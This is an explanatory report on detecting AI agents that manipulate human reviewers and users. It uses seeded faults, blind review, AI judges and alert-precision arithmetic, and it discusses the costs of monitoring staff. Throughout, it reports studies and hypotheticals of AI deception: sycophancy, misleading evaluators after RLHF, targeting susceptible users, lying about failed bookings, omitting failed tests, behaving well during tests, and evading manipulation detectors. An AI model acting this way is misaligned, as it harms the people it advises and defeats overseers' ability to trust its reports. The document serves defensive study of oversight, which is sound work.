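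Unlike someone overseeing an AI system, a screener checking planted luggage has nobody arguing that the bag is safe. If a company plants a faulty change without a note from the agent, it measures only whether the reviewer is paying attention. To measure persuasion, it could attach a persuasive but misleading note to a randomly chosen half of the planted faults. If reviewers catch 80% of the faults without a note and 55% with one, the notes account for the difference. The company would have to write the notes itself or have an AI write them for the purpose, because the agent under review might recognise the fault and honestly report it, or recognise the test and behave well until it ended.

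### Blind second reviewers

Seeded cases test only for faults someone thought to plant. To learn about real work, an organisation can send a sample of changes to a second reviewer who hasn't read the agent's notes.

Reviewers disagree even when nobody has influenced them, so the organisation first needs to know how often two blind reviewers do. Suppose they disagree on 15 of every 100 changes, and on 25 when one of them has read the agent's notes. The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. If the reviewer who read the notes was the one who approved the change in 21 of those 25 cases, the notes are almost certainly pushing people toward approval, since chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand trials. This holds only if the organisation chooses at random who reads the notes. Otherwise, the more lenient reviewers might be the ones who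 choose to read them.

Even then, the blind reviewer may be the one who is wrong. A good note can explain why an odd-looking line is safe, and someone who hasn't read it may reject the change needlessly. The organisation would therefore need a third person, with more time and better tools, to settle a sample of the disagreements. If most of the extra approvals from reviewers who read the notes turn out to be mistakes, the notes are doing harm, though the AI may have made honest mistakes in writing them.

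There seems to be little direct evidence on blind second review of AI systems' work. The closest paper, *Beyond AI advice*, reports that combining independent human and AI judgements gave more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. That supports keeping some judgements separate, but it doesn't show that comparing them would expose manipulation.

A capable AI could also exploit a gap in blind review. The second reviewer doesn't see the AI's arguments but does see its work, which can also mislead people. An agent can write flawed code that is hard to follow, or that passes the tests a reviewer is likely to try. Both reviewers would then approve the change, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

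### Drift over time, and influence aimed at a few people

An organisation may not be able to tell whether anything is wrong from a reviewer's approval rate alone, even if it rises for months. In one study, open-source reviewers approved more of the AI agents' code as they gained experience, but nobody knew whether the code had improved. Planting faults that were equally hard to spot throughout the study would have helped to answer that.

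Even planted cases can give a misleading trend. Screeners' scores rose over the four years of the airport study, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had grown used to the images. For code reviewers, familiarity with the planted faults could hide a real decline. Workload also affects scores. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues examined 642,035 planted images in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (2024) and found that screeners missed more of them the longer they worked without a break, especially when handling many bags a minute. These effects were small compared with the differences between individual screeners. It therefore makes sense to compare reviewers mainly with their own past results, and busy periods with other busy periods.

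A change of AI model offers a better test. If a company gives the new version to a random half of its reviewers a month before the rest, both groups have the same deadlines and planted cases. If the catch rate then falls only in the first group, that would suggest the new version is the cause.

Group comparisons can still miss influence aimed at a few people. Suppose a company has 50 reviewers who each catch 80% of faults. An AI agent targets the two who approve changes to the login system, and their catch rate falls to 40%. The company's average drops only to 78.4%. If each reviewer has seen 20 seeded faults, chance alone can move that average by about 2.5 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

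Individual scores would reveal a large fall. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% would catch 8 or fewer faults out of 20 only about once in 10,000 tries. A smaller fall would be much harder to find. If the agent reduced the two reviewers' catch rate to 65%, they would typically catch 13 of 20, and about four of the other 48 would do as badly by chance. Averages can also hide influence within one person's record. A reviewer whom the agent misleads only about the login system may do well on everything else, so a company should score the most sensitive parts of its code separately, although each score will then be based on even fewer cases.

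An agent could also push some people toward approving and others toward rejecting, for example to block a change that would restrict its access. These effects could cancel out in the approval rate, but both would increase the number of errors.

### When approval rises and quality doesn't

Two cases show what can happen when people's approval is the main measure of an AI system's quality. The first is an experiment on raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on raters' scores. Usually the scores used during training come from a second model, called a reward model, that has learned to imitate people's ratings.

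The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs, and training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

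| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the model's outputs after it was trained, but the share of outputs that were correct barely rose. In the first reading task, evaluators did worse than chance after the training. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more mistakes after the training, so the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

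Only the answer key revealed this problem, which would not have been visible in how the evaluators worked. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong programs often passed every test the programmers wrote. These programs were also harder to read, so the programmers had to rely on testing instead of following the logic. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

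#### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the claim that ordinary training caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report finding what they consider serious bugs in the code. The training software had cut the passages so short that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages. The model being trained often couldn't find the right answer and got no extra reward for giving it, so the obvious way to improve its score was to sound convincing. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

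Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model, but they supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to over 70%. When they shortened the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original fall, and using the older model or having it answer before reasoning probably contributed. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

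The online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many developers cut off long texts in training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates human raters who have no time to check a long document. But they accept that how unintended the result was is open to debate.

The dispute is about how often normal training teaches models to mislead people, and the experiment is now weak evidence on that. The dispute matters less for detection because, whatever produced the misleading outputs, real people approved more of them while working at least as hard as before.

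#### The ChatGPT update that users liked

The second case involved an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had some 500 million weekly users. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

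Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' unease.

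OpenAI had also trained the update on users' ratings, by adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A user who enjoys being agreed with is likely to give agreeable responses a thumbs-up and to prefer the new version in a test, so the test shared a weakness with the training it was supposed to check. The expert testers were less exposed to this weakness because they were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

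OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to reduce sycophancy. A few days later, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is its testers' judgement. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early, though volunteers who like being flattered could miss the same problem. The statement gives no figures for how sycophantic the model was before or after the withdrawal, so it doesn't show how large a change went undetected in the user tests.

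## Signals in the conversation: software that looks for manipulation

Users liked the sycophantic version of ChatGPT even though its flattery was visible in the text. Software can search such text for flattery, pressure and distortion, and it may catch what people fail to flag, as most participants in the AI Watchdog trial did.

The software is usually a second AI model acting as a judge. Its developer gives it some of the conversation and a list of tactics with definitions, and instructs it to report which tactics appear. To test the judge, people label a sample of the same text and the developer compares the two sets of labels. The results depend on how well the human labelers agree, and on whether the judge is given one reply, the whole conversation, or the conversation plus the documents it is about.

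### Six questions about a single reply

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple scheme to detect "dark patterns", which are design tricks that steer users against their own intentions. The researchers wrote 660 prompts to provoke such behaviour, partly with AI help, and sent them to 14 models. Three of those models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judged all 9,240 replies. Each judge saw one prompt and its reply, and answered yes or no for each of six categories. Three people labelled 1,680 of the same pairs.

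| Category | What counts as a yes | Judges' agreement with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | The reply makes the chatbot's own maker or product look better than its rivals | 0.44–0.49 |
| User retention | It tries to create a sense of friendship | 0.62–0.72 |
| Sycophancy | It is even slightly untruthful in order to reinforce the user's views | 0.27–0.73 |
| Anthropomorphism | It suggests that the chatbot is a person | 0.64–0.75 |
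| Harmful generation | It contains harmful or dangerous material | 0.90–0.98 |
| Sneaking | It changes the meaning of a text that the user wanted summarised or rephrased | 0.42–0.56 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures how much two labellers agree beyond chance. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

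Raw agreement can be misleading when a tactic is rare. Gemini's labels for sycophancy matched people's on 89% of replies. The published figures imply that people found sycophancy in only about 8% of replies, so labelling every reply "not sycophantic" would have matched their labels 92% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement of about 85% gives Gemini a κ of roughly 0.27. Gemini flagged 35% of the replies that people had called sycophantic, while GPT-4o flagged 87%.

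The choice of judge also changed the overall result. Averaged over the six categories, GPT-4o flagged dark patterns in 48% of replies, Gemini in 43% and Claude in 32%. For sneaking, the figures were 79%, 66% and 49%. Gemini also flagged brand bias in its own family of models less often than the other two judges did, so a company would be unwise to rely on a model to monitor others from the same family.

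The models that Kran and colleagues tested are now old, and their scores matter less than the disagreement between the judges. Agreement was highest on harmful generation, which mostly concerns dangerous content rather than manipulation of the reader. For code review, sneaking is probably the most relevant category, since an agent's note summarises work that the reviewer may not check. Agreement with people about sneaking was only moderate, even though the original text was usually a single sentence and was included in the judges' prompt.

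### Labels that came from the manipulator

A judge that sees one reply at a time can miss pressure that builds up over a conversation. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, published in October 2026, covers both single replies and the whole conversation. It puts a tag under each reply that uses one of 17 manipulative tactics, such as flattery or false scarcity. A reader who clicks on the reply sees the phrase highlighted and the tactic explained. A summary shows what share of the replies so far used a tactic, and which hidden aims they may have served.

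In the trial, 488 people asked an AI for advice. The AI had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Without the interface, people moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the AI was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with it.

However, the tags came from the AI itself, not from a detector. Before writing each reply, the AI had to plan which tactic it would use, if any, and the interface displayed the plan. The researchers had first tried a real classifier. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a κ between 0.352 and 0.486. The classifier's agreement with them was between 0.010 and 0.106, hardly better than chance, so they abandoned it. The trial therefore shows what an almost perfect detector might achieve, but building one remains an open problem. Every participant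 also talked to a manipulative AI, so the trial can't show how many people would reject good advice because of a mistaken tag.

People's messages may be easier to label than the AI's tactics. The researchers sorted 1,927 messages from participants who had the interface into 16 types of response, such as giving a counter-example or asking for the other side of the argument. Three labellers agreed at 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, though they had first practised together on 30 conversations.

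These messages only weakly indicated who had been persuaded. Participants who more often went along with the AI moved further toward its goal, but the correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. Only 4.6% of messages questioned the AI's motives, even though the interface repeatedly drew attention to manipulation, so a monitor that relied on reviewers to voice suspicion would usually not be triggered.

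### Signs that users are giving up their own judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could weaken someone's control over their own life: the AI could distort the person's picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values.

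A small model first discarded conversations unlikely to matter, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then read each remaining conversation and rated each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

Some of the signs were in what users wrote. They asked "what should I do" at every step, told the AI that it knew better than they did, or sent their partners messages it had drafted, word for word. The AI often encouraged this by confirming whatever the person already believed, and less often by making things up. In the worst cases, it told people who thought they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

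A severe risk of distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues checked the larger model against human labels and found that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on those that people had rated severe. The small model also discarded about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The researchers say that their figures aren't precise estimates.

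The ratings mostly describe how a conversation might affect someone, but a few conversations contained evidence of an actual effect. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted in a way that seemed to conflict with their values. Some of these people returned to the chat and wrote things like "it wasn't me" about a message the AI had drafted. The true rates are probably higher, because most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, and many people with regrets presumably never told the AI.

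A company couldn't use this system on its code reviewers without changing it. The first step would probably discard their conversations as technical, and the rating scheme rates help with technical tasks as "none". An engineer who let the AI decide whether a security check was necessary might therefore not be flagged. The low rate for software development is weak evidence that engineers keep their independence.

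A monitor could still use this idea by counting how often a reviewer asks the agent for a verdict before opening the code, or drops an objection without receiving new evidence. Following the same reviewer over several months would be better, which Sharma and colleagues couldn't do because they analysed each conversation separately. Even then, a trend could be hard to interpret. They found that risky patterns became more common in conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but couldn't tell whether the AI had changed, people had become more open with it, or different people were leaving ratings.

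### When the AI argues back

Some patterns appear only when someone objects. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study in which 72 employees of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and categorised the tactics in the model's responses.

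When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with them. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". According to Walsh, the model kept pushing its suggestions even when those suggestions were wrong.

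This escalation is attractive as a signal because a monitor can measure it without knowing the right answer, by comparing the AI's replies before and after an objection. But an AI that is right should also hold its position and offer more evidence when a reviewer objects. Walsh does not compare GPT-4's defence of good recommendations with its defence of bad ones, so the hit rate and false alarm rate are unknown. The signal would also miss an AI that manipulates calmly, and it can't be measured if the reviewer never objects. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may argue differently.

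It is more useful to check whether the reply deals with the objection. Suppose a reviewer asks what happens when a user submits an empty form. An honest agent can run the case and show the result. If the agent instead thanks the reviewer for a sharp question and describes how many other tests passed, a monitor could flag the exchange, whatever its tone. A mistaken flag would do little harm here, because the remedy is to run the test.

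An organisation could test whether escalation is a useful warning sign by using changes it already knows to be sound or faulty. Software would send the agent the same scripted doubts about each change, and the organisation would compare the replies. If the agent flatters and reassures as much when defending sound changes as faulty ones, escalation is only a habit of style and the monitor should ignore it.

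### A flagged message may have persuaded nobody

All these systems look for attempts at manipulation, which may fail. Almost any monitor would have flagged the AI agent that pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Such a flag is still useful because the agent may try the same thing on someone else. It is evidence about the agent, though, and doesn't show that a particular approval was a mistake.

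Manipulative wording can affect people separately from the content of a message. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 120 people each completed 12 tasks with AI responses that were either neutral or contained a manipulative cue. The cues were appeals to authority, urgency, what other people think, or the common good. An algorithm produced weak, medium and strong versions of each, intended to keep the meaning the same. A vulnerability score from 0 to 1 combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction. It averaged 0.22 for neutral responses and rose from 0.41 with weak appeals to authority to 0.74 with strong ones. The other kinds of cue followed the same pattern.

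The study also reports an accuracy of 86.4%, which is how often its model correctly predicted participants' behaviour, not how often it detected manipulation. The researchers don't say how accurate it would have been to always guess the most common behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether 86.4% is impressive. Other figures are also uncertain, because Asif and colleagues give the correlation between the strength of the cues and the vulnerability score as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another, and one reported effect size is about twice what its test statistic implies.

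Akbulut et al. and Sabour et al. studied less controlled conversations and found a weaker link between cues and effects. This may be because Asif et al. tried to vary only the wording, while in an open conversation the AI's choice of facts and arguments also affects people, perhaps more than the wording does.

Selective facts can therefore persuade someone without any wording that a monitor would flag, as the book-shopping chatbot's flat descriptions of rival books may have done. An agent comparing two ways to fix a bug could describe its preferred fix in three lively paragraphs and the alternative in one dull sentence. Each statement could be true and the tone mild, and a judge with a list of 17 tactics might find none of them.

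To find out whether flagged notes affect reviewers, an organisation also has to look at the reviewers' decisions. It could check whether they miss more planted faults when a monitor has flagged the agent's note. But an agent may be most manipulative when its work has the most serious faults, and those faults could be harder to find whatever the note says. Assigning manipulative and plain notes at random, as in a test with seeded cases, would avoid that problem.

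### What a monitor needs to see

An AI judge can't notice that a summary left something out unless it knows what was there. Levy and colleagues found that AI judges were generally good at spotting biased advocacy on factual questions when they had the source documents, but not without them. In code review, the sources would include the code itself, the full test results and a record of what the agent did, all kept where the agent can't edit them.

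This makes monitoring more expensive, but checking a note is still a narrower job than reviewing the code. If the note states that all 40 login tests passed, the monitor can look up the results without deciding whether the login system is secure. If it finds that two failed and the note left them out, the reviewer has something specific to examine. Many decisions, such as whether to continue a line of research, depend on judgements that can't be settled by checking documents. In those cases, a monitor can still check the facts in the AI's argument, but it can't establish that the conclusion is wrong.

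### Models that manipulate only some people

An organisation might prefer to test a model once, before anyone uses it, instead of reading people's conversations. Past results with this approach are discouraging. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In some conversations, these users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as returning to drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement.

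The trained model learned to recognise the susceptible 2% from details about them in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. When the researchers mixed ordinary safety training into the process, the test scores improved but the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly changed.

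AI judges did better when they read the model's conversations with the simulated users. They caught blatant cases, such as encouragement to use drugs, but sometimes missed subtle ones. Williams and colleagues also used a judge to remove bad conversations from the training data. In a booking task, a model trained without this filter learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. A model trained with the filter didn't lie about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which the judge was less likely to catch. A company that trains a model against its manipulation monitor could likewise end up with manipulation that the monitor doesn't detect.

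The models' written reasoning only partly showed what they were doing. When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It sometimes wrote about manipulating the user for the user's own good, but it rarely stated a harmful motive. A monitor that searched the reasoning for bad intentions would therefore have missed most of these cases.

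These were simulations with small models, and the simulated users' feedback was cruder than most real people's. Later evidence from real users partly supports the results. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 user-rated conversations and found that those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their own values, probably because many of them regretted it. OpenAI's sycophantic update, trained partly on such ratings, is also consistent with the idea that user feedback can reward the wrong behaviour.

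But companies don't have to train directly on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies on how helpful, honest and harmless they were. The model picked the best reply from a set for each of 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over someone's judgement. The replies it picked were about as likely to take over that judgement as the average reply. Neither this test nor the user ratings show a real model singling out susceptible people.

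An organisation can test for targeting more directly. Williams and colleagues gave their trained model two requests that differed only in the user's character traits, and it answered them very differently. A company could submit the same faulty code change under several invented reviewer profiles, such as a new employee who defers to the agent and a sceptic who always runs the tests, and compare the notes the agent writes for each. Some differences would be harmless, since a newcomer needs more explanation. But if the agent discloses a failed test to the sceptic and omits it for the newcomer, the company has good reason to recheck what the agent has been telling real newcomers.

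## How often an alert would be right, and what acting on it costs

All of these signals also appear when no AI has steered anyone. A company that acts on them needs to know the precision of its alerts, the share that are correct. Precision depends on both the detector and how common steering is.

### Ten steered reviews in 10,000

Suppose a company's reviewers check 10,000 code changes, and an AI agent steers them in 10 of those reviews. A detector with an 80% hit rate flags 8 of the 10. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it also flags about 500 of the other 9,990. Only 8 of the roughly 508 alerts are right, a precision of about 1.6%.

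Real detectors may do worse than the invented detector of steering. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through a nearly identical case, in which 10,000 employees of American security agencies take lie detector tests and 10 of them are spies. A test set to catch 80% of the spies would flag about 1,600 innocent employees, or 200 for each spy caught. That figure assumes an accuracy of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent employee nine times out of ten. The Council thought polygraphs were very unlikely to be that accurate. The invented detector would score about 0.96 on the same scale.

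The same test is far more useful on people already under suspicion. The Council describes a weaker test, with an accuracy of 0.80, set to catch half of the people who are lying. If half of those tested are lying, someone who fails has an 81% chance of lying, but if only one in 1,000 is lying, the chance is 0.4%. A company should likewise take an alert more seriously when investigating a security hole that got through review than when screening every approval.

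A short formula gives the effect of an alert at any base rate:

odds after the alert = odds before × (hit rate / false alarm rate)

An alert from the hypothetical detector multiplies the odds of steering by 16 (80% divided by 5%). A second, independent signal of the same quality would multiply them by 16 again.

| Share of reviews in which the AI steers the reviewer | Precision with one signal | Precision when two independent signals agree |
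|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.5% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real company, and that could change overnight if a new version of an agent started misleading every reviewer who uses it. The total number of alerts could reveal such a change even though single alerts are unreliable. If the number of steered reviews rose from 10 to 100, alerts would rise from about 508 to 575, while chance typically moves the total by only about 22. But alerts would rise by about the same amount if the false alarm rate went from 5% to 5.7%, perhaps because of a busy month.

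### When two signals share a cause

Requiring two signals before raising an alert seems to solve much of the problem. In the example, both signals would flag about 6 of the 10 steered reviews and only 25 of the others, a precision of 20%. However, the company would miss nearly four steered reviews instead of two. It could apply the second signal only to the 508 reviews that the first had flagged. If the second signal takes ten minutes of someone's time per review, that would take about 85 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 for every review.

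This calculation assumes that the two signals give false alarms for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that the signals are fast reading and copying from the agent's note, and tiredness causes both. Reviewers are tired in 5% of unsteered reviews, and each signal then goes off 80% of the time. When reviewers are rested, each signal goes off about 1% of the time. Each signal alone still has a false alarm rate of 5%, but the two now go off together in about 320 unsteered reviews instead of 25. Precision falls to 2%, hardly better than with one signal.

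A better pair of checks would be whether the reviewer opened the riskiest file and whether the agent's note matches the test results. A reviewer's tiredness can't make the agent's note inaccurate. A very complicated change could still set off both checks, because the agent is more likely to describe it wrongly and the reviewer is more likely to skip part of it.

A company can measure the overlap by taking 1,000 reviews in which it knows the agent's note was honest and complete, and counting how often both signals went off. If the signals were independent, this would happen two or three times. In the tiredness example, it would happen about 32 times.

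### False alarms in banks and staff vetting

The fraud that banks look for is even rarer. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) reported 252,626 cases of APP fraud in 2023. That year, people made 4.5 billion transactions through Faster Payments, the country's main system for instant transfers. That is roughly one case for every 18,000 payments, although a case can include several payments. At that base rate, the invented detector would stop more than 1,100 genuine payments for each fraudulent one.

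FICO reported a ratio that looks far better, three false alarms to one real fraud, for a system that used phone call data. If that system had screened every payment and caught half of the frauds, it would have wrongly flagged only about one genuine payment in 12,000. It may well have screened a riskier selection of payments, where that ratio is easier to achieve.

Official figures don't show how often payment firms' fraud alerts are wrong. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, found that firms had added warnings, holds and questions. But the firms supplied no comparable data on false positive rates or the number of legitimate payments they had delayed. One firm said it was stopping fewer genuine payments than at first, but gave no number. UK Finance has acknowledged that fraud detection always produces some false positives, and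 that it doesn't collect figures on the APP payments that firms prevent.

In the United States, continuous vetting software checks records about people with security clearances and raises an alert when it finds something of concern. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and classed 92% of them as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high. A low-risk alert may correctly report a minor problem, so the 2% doesn't measure how many alerts were correct. But staff had to go through about 50 alerts for each one they classed as high risk.

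Reviewing those alerts took 13 days on average, and a security director at the contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new posts. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter at the Pentagon agency that does most of the government's background investigations. All these figures are rough, since a report on clearance data by Congress's audit office (GAO, 2025) found that more than 60% of the data it examined were unreliable.

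Monitoring AI systems has the same problem. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* used AI judges to evaluate a model's responses to 50,000 random user prompts and warned that many of the judges' positives were probably false.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Whether 1.6% is too low depends on what the company does with an alert. A response is worth its cost if

precision > cost of the response / loss it would prevent

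Suppose a steered approval that nobody notices takes 100 hours of work to fix. The table compares four responses, using invented figures for the effort each takes and assuming each works.

| Response to an alert | Cost each time | Loss prevented if the alert is right | Lowest precision at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague takes a second look at the change | 20 minutes | 100 hours | 0.3% |
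| Someone checks the AI's conversation with the reviewer | 1 hour | 100 hours | 1% |
| The reviewer rests or switches to other work for half a day | 4 hours | 100 hours | 4% |
| The company removes the reviewer from the task and trains a replacement | 300 hours | 400 hours (four later mistakes) | 75% |

A single signal with a precision of 1.6% is enough to justify a second review, because reviewing all 508 changes again would take about 170 hours and could save up to 800 hours. A colleague should do the second review without seeing the agent's note. If they find nothing wrong, no further action is needed, and the original reviewer never has to be told about the alert.

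Checking the conversation against the code and test results takes more work but can explain what went wrong. If the agent left out a failed test, the company can look for the same omission in the agent's other notes. If the notes were accurate, overreliance or tiredness becomes a more likely explanation.

More false alarms are acceptable than the table implies if the response to an alert is a rest break. In the tiredness example, almost all of the 320 false alerts involved tired reviewers, who needed a break even though the agent wasn't steering them. But if the agent is misleading people, a rested reviewer will come back to the same arguments, so moving the reviewer to work that doesn't involve that agent is safer.

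Removing a reviewer is different because most of the harm falls on one person and may last for years. Even with two independent signals, four out of five reviewers the company removed would have done nothing unusual. Counting alerts against a person doesn't solve this. A reviewer who handles 20 changes a day, with a false alarm rate of 5%, would collect about one false alert every working day. Within a month, every reviewer's record would look damning to anyone who hadn't worked out how many false alerts to expect.

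Even a correct alert doesn't prove that the reviewer did anything wrong, since the AI may have deceived a careful person. Accusing the reviewer would also discourage others from admitting that the agent had nearly talked them into something, and those admissions are among the most useful evidence a company can get. A company can rotate all reviewers on a fixed schedule to limit how long an agent has to influence any one of them, without singling anybody out.

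The National Research Council describes agencies that use what it calls a "friendly" threshold for polygraph tests. These agencies investigate a fair number of employees further but eventually judge almost none of them deceptive. The Council accepts that this policy might deter some spies, though it would miss most of them. Deterrence would do little to protect reviewers from manipulation, because they can't be deterred from a mistake they haven't noticed. But a company can still set a low threshold for rechecking the work and a very high one for taking any action against the reviewer.

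### Objections to monitoring reviewers

Monitoring for manipulation would mean watching staff closely, even if the company never accused anyone. The National Research Council warned that routine polygraph testing with frequent false alarms could make innocent employees anxious and less productive, and discourage good candidates from applying. It also warned that agencies might trust the test too much and relax their other precautions. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) concluded that the government should not rely on polygraphs to screen employees.

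Some detection needs no data about the reviewer. Software can compare the agent's notes with the test results, and the company can plant faulty changes and report only the team's score. Where the company does need individual records, it could restrict them to its most sensitive code, delete them after a few weeks and keep them from the managers who set pay. The Department of Energy narrowed its polygraph screening in a similar way, from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Such limits reduce the intrusion but don't end it, because a log of the files someone opened also shows when they took breaks.

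Monitoring could also make reviewers too cautious. If alerts follow approvals, the easiest way to avoid one is to reject the change. Suppose reviewers used to reject 2% of sound changes and now reject 6% to avoid alerts. In 10,000 reviews, 10 of them steered, they would block about 400 more sound changes.

Banks may face a similar temptation. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud, which gives them a reason to turn away customers who merely look risky. Frontier Economics heard concerns about this but concluded that the risk was limited, partly because several large firms said they had not materially changed how they accept and monitor customers. This is only mildly reassuring because it relies on the firms' own accounts. A company that oversees AI can test for excess caution directly by planting changes it knows are sound and checking how many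 are rejected. It should also examine rejections as often as approvals.

A third danger is that whoever controls the detector will use it against people who disagree with them. For example, if an engineer opposes a release after discussing its risks with an AI, a manager who wants the release could cite an alert as evidence that the AI had manipulated the engineer. The engineer would struggle to disprove this. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of whether auditors can detect hidden intentions in AI output, points out that the boundary between helpful persuasion and covert manipulation often depends on the user and the setting. The study had clean output from the same model to compare with the manipulated output, but a company usually does not.

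The best protection is a rule that an alert can be grounds for reviewing a decision but not for settling it. The manager would still have to show what was wrong with the engineer's argument. Someone with no stake in the release should handle the dispute, and the company could publish how often the detector flags people who agree with management and people who don't. If it flags objectors three times as often and their arguments turn out to be just as sound as everyone else's, the detector is biased. These rules depend on the goodwill of the people who run the system, so the objection is still largely valid in a company whose managers already punish disagreement.

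### When a model learns to avoid the detector

All these calculations treat the hit rate as fixed, but it can fall if the AI changes how it persuades people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested software trained to recognise replies in which an assistant exploited a customer's vulnerability to push a hidden goal. On the scale the National Research Council used for polygraphs, where 50% is guessing, a detector trained only on overt pushes scored 88.3% on pushes written in the style of a caring friend but 48.0% on pushes that consisted of plain facts.

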